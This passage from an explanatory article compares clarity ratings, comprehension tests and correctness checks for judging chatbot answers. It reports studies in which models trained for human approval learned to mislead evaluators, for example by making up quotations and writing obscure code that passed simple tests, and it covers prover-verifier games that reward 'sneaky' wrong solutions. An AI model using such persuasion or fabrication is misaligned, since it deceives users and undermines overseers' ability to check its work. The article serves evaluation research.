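| **Programs, two easy tests** | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

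Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, but evaluators accepted many more wrong answers. To make the false approval rates comparable, the researchers calculated them only from questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 for each task. In the first case, evaluators ended up giving the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though they could read the passage.

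Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two passage experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on passage answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds versus 540).

The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the substitute rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passages, the reward depended only on choosing the right option, so training did not reward the model for explaining its choice well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Someone comparing the models by approval alone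 could have preferred the model that had learned to persuade people over the one trained on true correctness.

### Approved programs that were harder to read

Training on the two easy tests also made wrong programs harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one example, the original model's program kept its main logic in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the error. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so evaluators wrote tests instead, and the program passed all of them. But it passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original program.

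The trained model's programs therefore became more persuasive but less comprehensible. Evaluators approved them more often and would probably have rated them less clear, though nobody collected clarity ratings. The answers about passages may have changed differently. The original model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, while the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and so probably easier to follow. The trained model also became better at inventing evidence. In one case, it convinced an evaluator that the wrong answer was right by making up quotations full of economic statistics.

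Training for approval can make answers clearer or more obscure, depending on how people check them. It favors smooth arguments when people read the reasoning. When people test the result instead, code only has to pass a few simple tests, and obscure code may even win more approval by discouraging them from reading it.

### Problems with the set-up

It is less certain that ordinary RLHF would have these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages very short. According to GPT-4o, which they used to compare the short and full versions, about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of finding the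 right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version, this time giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

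When the researchers removed the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, though it stayed close to chance. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing passages alone caused the original pattern.

They also didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time is still wrong 28% of the time, and higher accuracy alone can't rule out that evaluators find those wrong answers more convincing than before.

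Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the passage from the reward model, but a weaker one for hiding most of it from the model being trained, since a developer would normally want that model to read the text it is answering questions about.

The programming experiment had milder problems, and Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain that model. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The original study is still good evidence that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models after training, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a well-built system. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human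 approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Training answers to be easy to check

Rewarding only correctness avoids the incentive to persuade, but it doesn't keep answers clear. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for right final answers (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

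The researchers' alternative was to train the model for checkability in a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one that scores how likely they are to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The game runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
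2. They train the prover against this verifier. Half the time they instruct it to be "helpful" and reward it for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. The other half, they instruct it to be "sneaky" and reward it for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, then begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

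Training on the sneaky solutions helps each new verifier catch the latest tricks, so the helpful prover has to write correct solutions that the verifier can distinguish from convincing wrong ones. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct and the verifier would accept them all, while rejecting every wrong solution that any similar prover could write. The researchers call these properties completeness and soundness, and real models achieve them only approximately.

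The sneaky role and the known answers are important. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, even with wrong answers, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% in early rounds. This is the same collapse as in the invented example, with a small model in place of the human raters.

In a test of whether the game also helped people, 75 contractors judged solutions as right or wrong, again in 45 seconds and without a calculator or scratch paper. Over successive rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were only about as easy to check as those the model had written before training, but many more of them were right.

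Kirchner and colleagues also report that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, which would suggest that tricks that fool a small model also fool humans. The researchers acknowledge that practice or fatigue may have affected this result, because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. The main study left out problems that the model always solved or always failed, about a third of the total in each round.

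A bigger limitation is that the game requires an answer key, and most of the answers that researchers rate for clarity are to questions without one. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write more checkable answers to other problems, but they didn't test this.

### The accuracy cost and the translator

The model trained to write easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the first model's accuracy at about 60% and the second's at about 80%.

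Writing for a reader can interfere with a model's problem-solving, perhaps because the model works out its answer in the same text that the reader sees. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for readers, and Kim and Lee tested this. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer, and did so 99.8% of the time on new problems.

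| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | 9.6% |
| **Solver trained only to be right** | 57.0% |
| **Solver followed by translator** | 56.9% |
| **Ordinary prover-verifier game** | 22.3% |

Separating the two jobs removed almost all of the accuracy loss in this test. However, the comparison may overstate the translator's benefit, because the prover in the ordinary game couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another major cause of its low accuracy. They also used small, old models. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but no one tested whether people found them easier to check.

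Because the translator keeps the solver's answer, it also keeps the solver's mistakes, and this solver was wrong 43% of the time. The training reward partly discourages the translator from making wrong answers convincing, but only a human study could show how often a tidy translation would mislead someone. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so it need not show how the solver reached that answer.

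### Clear reasoning traces and useful ones

Models produce reasoning traces to reach an answer. Developers may also show these traces to users or use them to train smaller models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how clear people found four kinds of trace with how well each worked as training material.

The questions were about overlapping periods of time, such as where else a person worked while employed at a certain university. The first of the four kinds of trace was DeepSeek R1's original reasoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, a summary and an explanation of that reasoning. A simple program produced the fourth by stating how the periods were related and picking out the relevant fact, so these traces were always correct.

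For each kind of trace, a separate group of 25 people rated five examples on five-point scales. The researchers also trained four small models on each kind.

| Trace | "I understood the reasoning" | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand | Value as training material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1's original** | 3.46 | 3.46 | 4.65 | Best for three of the four models |
| **Summary** | 4.55 | 4.54 | 2.87 | Usually in between |
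| **Explanation** | 4.27 | 4.28 | 2.92 | Usually in between |
| **Written by a program** | 4.56 | 4.84 | 2.31 | Among the weakest |

The traces that people found hardest to follow were usually the best training material, and those they found easiest were among the worst. Selecting training material for high comprehensibility ratings would have produced less accurate models.

This doesn't mean that obscurity helps a model learn, because the traces also differed in content. The original traces were long and contained far more reasoning, while the program's traces had only two short steps, which left readers little to misunderstand. A fairer test would compare clear and obscure traces with the same content. The paper is also careless in reporting some details. It gives both 100 and 125 as the number of participants, and it describes the ratings as medians, though figures like 3.46 are almost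 certainly averages. The gap of about one point between the original traces and the others is too large for these reporting errors to explain.

Even a clear and correct trace doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a longer companion paper by the same researchers, reports that correct traces led to right answers on only 28% of test problems. Training on deliberately wrong traces didn't consistently make models less accurate.

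### Traces that weaker models can use

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied whether traces help weaker models, rather than people. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's trace, always starting from the beginning, and had them finish the problem from each one. They measured a trace's usefulness as the small models' average accuracy across all portions. They tested traces from 12 reasoning models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions.

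The paper concludes that the best-performing models' traces rank lowest in usefulness, but its results are more mixed. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, came 11th out of 12 in usefulness, and GPT-OSS-20B, the second most accurate, came ninth. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, came first and third in usefulness. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, but the correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17. The low usefulness ranks of the two most accurate models are a good reason not to assume that a more capable model gives better explanations, but 12 models are too few to show that capability makes traces less useful.

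Useful traces were sometimes also easier to check. When a small model looked for errors that the researchers had planted in maths traces, its warnings were more reliable for models whose traces were more useful (correlation of 0.90). The science questions showed no such link after the researchers accounted for length, probably because checking those answers requires facts that a small model doesn't know.

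Three publicly available reward models gave scores that were almost unrelated to a trace's usefulness. Training on such scores would therefore do little to make a model write traces that a weaker reader can use.

In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, people rated DeepSeek R1's traces the least comprehensible, even though the traces ranked third for usefulness to weaker models. Length may be part of the reason, since longer traces tended to be more useful to the small models but can exhaust a human reader. Kirchner and colleagues' work on the prover-verifier game had suggested a closer match between small models and people, but it measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not how clear they found the solutions. Small models may therefore predict reasonably well what people can check, but poorly what they find easy to read.

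## Combining clarity ratings with checks of understanding and correctness

Clarity ratings, comprehension tests and correctness checks each reveal problems that the others don't. Researchers who want to show that one chatbot gives better answers than another should therefore use all three on the same answers.

The plan below is for a study of two chatbots that each answer 100 questions about bowel cancer screening. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) timed physicians doing similar work, and the figure for step 4 follows from their results. The other figures are rough estimates.

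| Step | Approximate cost | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Specialists write an answer key** | 50 hours | Specialists who adjust their standards to fit a well-written answer |
| **2. Researchers plant errors in copies of 40 right answers** | 10 hours | Evaluators who approve almost everything |
| **3. Novices rate clarity and take a test** | 90 hours of novices' time, and 50 hours to write the test | Answers that feel clear but leave readers unable to use them |
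| **4. Specialists mark every claim** | 80 hours | Clear answers that are wrong |
| **5. Researchers report the results jointly** | A day or two | A chatbot that wins on clarity while misleading more people |

A survey that collected only clarity ratings for the same 200 answers, with five readers each spending two minutes on an answer, would take about 33 hours, so the full study takes more than eight times as many hours. The easiest way to save time is to test comprehension on a random third of the questions, which avoids most of the test-writing.

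### Writing the answer key first

For each question, the key should list the points that a good answer must contain and the claims that would make it wrong, with a source for each. As with the points for a comprehension test, specialists should settle these before they see any answers, because the answers can influence what they look for. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten laypeople to write criteria for judging chatbot answers in nutrition or maths. Five language models did the same. All of them wrote some criteria from the question alone, then revised or added to them after seeing three answers. The criteria from the experts, laypeople and models then became more alike, because they concerned things already in the answers. Criteria written this way could easily miss an essential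 point that every answer leaves out.

The three sources also had different criteria for a good answer. For a question about diet and Crohn's disease, a dietitian wanted a specific formula for how much fluid to drink, while a layperson wanted a basic definition of the disease. A model's criterion was "clear, actionable dietary advice" suited to the patient, which an answer could meet while giving the wrong amount of fluid.

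The researchers propose combining the sources in stages. Experts would supply the factual criteria, laypeople would say what makes an answer usable, and models would add routine checks of whether it followed the instructions. This division of labour is sensible, but it is based on interviews with 20 people and on older models with very simple prompts. Experts should still use what they learn from the answers, since those in the study wrote useful new criteria when they noticed errors. Researchers can allow such additions if they apply them to both chatbots and report which ones came late.

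### Planting known errors

A good chatbot may give only three wrong answers in 100, too few to show whether readers would notice a mistake. Researchers can create more wrong answers by changing one fact in an answer that a specialist has confirmed as right. For example, "People with a positive result should have a colonoscopy" might become "People with a positive result should repeat the test in a year". The length, tone and layout stay the same, and each reader sees only one version.

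Comparing the clarity ratings of the original and altered versions shows whether an error makes an answer seem less clear, an effect that Shekar and colleagues couldn't isolate. If readers accept 60% of 40 altered answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and differences between readers will widen it.

Planted errors also test the specialists. If they miss eight of the 40, they have probably missed mistakes in the chatbots' own answers too.

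An error inserted by hand may contradict the next sentence, which makes it easier to catch than a mistake that runs through the whole answer. Researchers can adjust the surrounding text to match, or have a model write convincing wrong answers, as the "sneaky" model did in the prover-verifier game. They should exclude all altered answers from the chatbots' scores. In a medical study, they must also tell participants afterwards which claims were false.

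### Marking each novice's reply twice

Novices rate clarity straight after reading an answer and then take a test based on the key. The test is harder to mark when the answer they read was wrong. For example, someone who reads the altered advice about positive results and replies "repeat the test in a year" has understood the text correctly but is misinformed.

Researchers should mark each reader's reply against the model's answer to measure comprehension, and against the answer key to check whether the reader came away with the right advice. If replies score well against the model's answer but badly against the key, the answer needs correcting. If the answer is correct but replies score badly against both, it needs clearer writing. Both answers could get the same clarity rating.

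### Marking sentences or whole answers

Specialists can mark the correctness of each sentence or of an answer as a whole. Bologna and colleagues had six physicians do both. They used 100 questions from real patients, with one answer each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer. When marking by sentence, they judged six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
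|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on correctness** | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| **Agreement on relevance** | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| **Time per answer** | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |
| **Correctness of GPT-4's answers** | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| **Correctness of Llama's answers** | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| **Correctness of physicians' answers** | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend marking correctness for each sentence and relevance for the whole answer. This makes sense, since a reader can often check a factual claim on its own but can't tell whether one sentence is relevant without considering the rest.

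The high agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks, however, because the agreement coefficient, Randolph's kappa, assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of categories. It is therefore high whenever nearly every verdict is the same. The researchers also combined the sentence marks into a single verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and kappa for those verdicts was 0.88. If the scores in the table are the shares of verdicts that called an answer right, physicians who picked the answers to fail at random, at the same rates, would still have agreed about 94% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.87. The study therefore shows that the physicians agreed that most answers were right, but it doesn't show that they would agree on which ones were wrong, which the researchers could have tested by planting errors in the answers.

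Marking only three sentences per answer gave ratings that correlated above 0.8 with those from marking six, for about half the work. That may be enough to compare the average accuracy of two chatbots, but not to decide whether a particular answer is right. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is false, a random sample of three will include it only three times in eight. To judge a single answer, specialists need to mark every sentence. For an answer of this length, that would take each specialist about ten minutes and cost a little over $4 at the study's rate of $25 an hour.

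The physicians' answers gained most from sentence marking, rising from 0.78 to 0.99. They were also the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that evaluators mistook length and a more elaborate style for correctness when they judged whole answers. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern well, and style may matter more, because GPT-4's answers were only slightly longer than the physicians' but scored about as high as Llama's.

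The lower scores may also have been partly fair. A short answer can leave out something essential even if every sentence is true, and a person marking one sentence at a time may not notice the omission. The evaluators agreed poorly about whether answers communicated risks, whichever method they used, perhaps because they had to think of what was missing. Specialists should therefore mark every sentence for false claims, then compare the whole answer with the key's list of essential points. Reporting false claims and omissions separately would show which of them lowered a short answer's score.

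### Whether an AI judge can check correctness

Marking claims takes specialists a lot of time, so researchers may want to give the job to a language model. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. In each field, GPT-4 and the experts chose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions. Ten laypeople per field later did the same.

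| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts with one another** | 75% | 72% |
| **GPT-4 with experts** | 64% | 60% |
| **GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts** | 68% | 64% |
| **GPT-4 with laypeople** | 80% | 80% |

With two options, random choices would agree 50% of the time. GPT-4's choices were closer to those of laypeople than to those of experts, so using it to check laypeople's approval could repeat their mistakes.

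GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 56% of the time and with the psychologists 80% of the time about which answer was more accurate. Each figure covers only about ten questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The explanations for the choices are more informative. The experts objected to harmful advice, such as suggesting a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, which GPT-4 often overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, whereas the experts preferred short, plain ones.

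Newer models are probably much better than GPT-4 at finding errors. In *CQA-EVAL*, GPT-4o agreed with physicians about correctness roughly as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But the physicians rated about 97% of the answers correct when they assessed them sentence by sentence, so a judge that marked everything correct would also have agreed with them almost all the time.

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had AI judges and 15 paid workers rate health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, with separate scores for clarity and accuracy. The AI judges' scores were very stable and fell within a narrow range. The workers' scores varied more, and the researchers found them more sensitive to subtle factual differences. Some of that variation could be noise, since the workers were everyday chatbot users rather than medical experts. But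 the AI judges' stability is not evidence that they were accurate, because a judge that gives every answer nearly the same score is also stable.

AI can be more useful when it points to specific errors than when it gives an accuracy score such as 3 out of 5, because an expert can confirm or reject a report of a particular faulty step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof written by a person. Within hours of the draft's release, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

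Researchers should first run the AI judge on the planted errors and their unaltered originals, and report how often it approves wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. If it does well, specialists can check every answer it flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose it flags 40 of 200 answers and specialists confirm that 30 are wrong. They also check a random 40 of the 160 unflagged answers and find two wrong, which suggests about eight among the 160. The estimated total is 38 wrong answers, or 19%.

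The judge's own count of 40 errors would have been almost right, but only because its ten false alarms roughly cancelled out the estimated eight errors it missed. That estimate is rough because it is based on only two errors in the sample. Specialists checked 80 answers instead of 200. This method estimates the overall error rate but doesn't identify every wrong answer, so it is less suitable when people will act on each answer.

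### Comparing two models on clarity and correctness

Suppose the study gives these results for two models, A and B, with 100 answers each. An answer counts as "clear" if novices rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear and right** | 64 | 68 |
| **Clear and wrong** | 26 | 7 |
| **Unclear and right** | 6 | 17 |
| **Unclear and wrong** | 4 | 8 |
| **All clear answers** | 90 | 75 |
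| **All right answers** | 70 | 85 |

A has more clear answers than B, 90 to 75, so it would rank first in an ordinary survey. But B has more correct answers, 85 to 70, and about a quarter as many that are both clear and wrong. Of the clear answers, 71% of A's are correct (64 out of 90), compared with 91% of B's (68 out of 75).

A lack of clarity is also a better sign of error in B's answers than in A's. Readers found 80% of B's right answers clear but only 47% of its wrong ones. For A, the figures are 91% and 87%, so an error hardly affects how clear the answer seems.

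If unclear answers neither help nor harm readers, B is the better choice no matter how much harm a clear wrong answer does, because it has at least as many clear right answers as A and fewer clear wrong ones. Rewriting could improve B further. If an editor made all of B's answers clear without changing their content, B would have 85 clear right answers and 15 clear wrong ones. That is more clear wrong answers than before, but still fewer than A's 26.

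With 100 answers per model, the difference of 19 clear but wrong answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 29, if the answers are independent. The difference of four clear and right answers could easily be due to chance. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question usually gives a more precise result.

Many papers report only the totals. If they use the same set of answers for both measures, a reader can still work out limits on the number of clear wrong answers:

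minimum = clear answers + wrong answers − all answers (or 0 if this is negative)

maximum = clear answers or wrong answers, whichever is fewer

A must have between 20 and 30 answers that are clear but wrong, and B between 0 and 15, so the totals alone show that A has more. Averages such as 4.3 for clarity and 4.1 for accuracy don't allow this calculation, which is a good reason to publish counts.

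Researchers should add the test results to the same table, reported as the share of novices who could give the right advice after reading. Some of B's 68 clear, correct answers may still have left readers unable to say what to do.

### When an answer is right but nobody understands it

In mathematics, a computer can now settle whether an answer is correct before anyone understands it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He made it with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres writes that there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

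The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified the proof after four checks:

- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

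None of these checks requires knowing why the hypothesis is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that Anthropic soon used Claude to produce a shorter "readable edition" of about 478,000 lines. At five seconds a line, reading it would still take about 17 weeks of full-time work. Dehaye, who has done research on the function behind the hypothesis, didn't consider it an elegant proof. The edition is easier to study because it is shorter, but that doesn't show that anyone has understood it.

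A computer also can't settle whether a proof answers the question people care about. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed a computer-checked proof about a central theory in particle physics. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the proof concerned Yang–Mills theory, so the reviewers had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. An answer key for a survey needs the same scrutiny, since an answer can match a key that leaves out the most important point.

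Many mathematicians regard understanding as the main purpose of their work. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas that people could study and teach. AI can weaken the connection between solving problems and understanding them by producing correct results faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

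The mathematician and AI researcher Timothy Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects people's idea of understanding to change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that some earlier human proofs are also too long for any one person to absorb fully. Groups have understood those proofs together, and may do the same with AI proofs. This is plausible and testable. Mathematicians who understand a proof together should be able to explain its main ideas and use them on another problem, even if each person can explain only part of the proof.

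STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video with each submission to its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the requirement by warning that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author presenting the main ideas, difficulties and results. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

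Explaining a result is better evidence of understanding than claiming to understand it. But an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI, and a reviewer who judges the talk by how smoothly it goes is doing something close to rating its clarity. Live questions, such as which step fails if an assumption is removed, would be a harder test but would take more time. STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions or more, and just watching 1,600 videos of 25 minutes each would take about 667 hours.

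The video also tests only the author, so researchers still need to test whether readers understand a proof. If readers use a plain-language explanation instead of the code, someone must check that explanation for errors, because the computer has verified only the code.

### A checklist for reading a published survey

- **Who rated clarity?** The ratings of doctors don't show how clear patients find an answer.
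- **Did readers take a test?** Look for questions about the content and for the scores of people who hadn't read the answer.
- **Who decided which answers were right?** Check whether they wrote the key in advance and marked answers without knowing the source.
- **How many answers were wrong?** A handful of errors can't show whether readers notice mistakes.
- **If an AI judge checked correctness, how many known errors did it catch?** High agreement with experts means little if nearly every answer was right.
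- **How many answers were both clear and wrong?** If the paper gives only totals, calculate the minimum and maximum.
- **Does the conclusion match the measurement?** Replace "better answers" with "answers that these readers called clear" and see whether the claim still matters.
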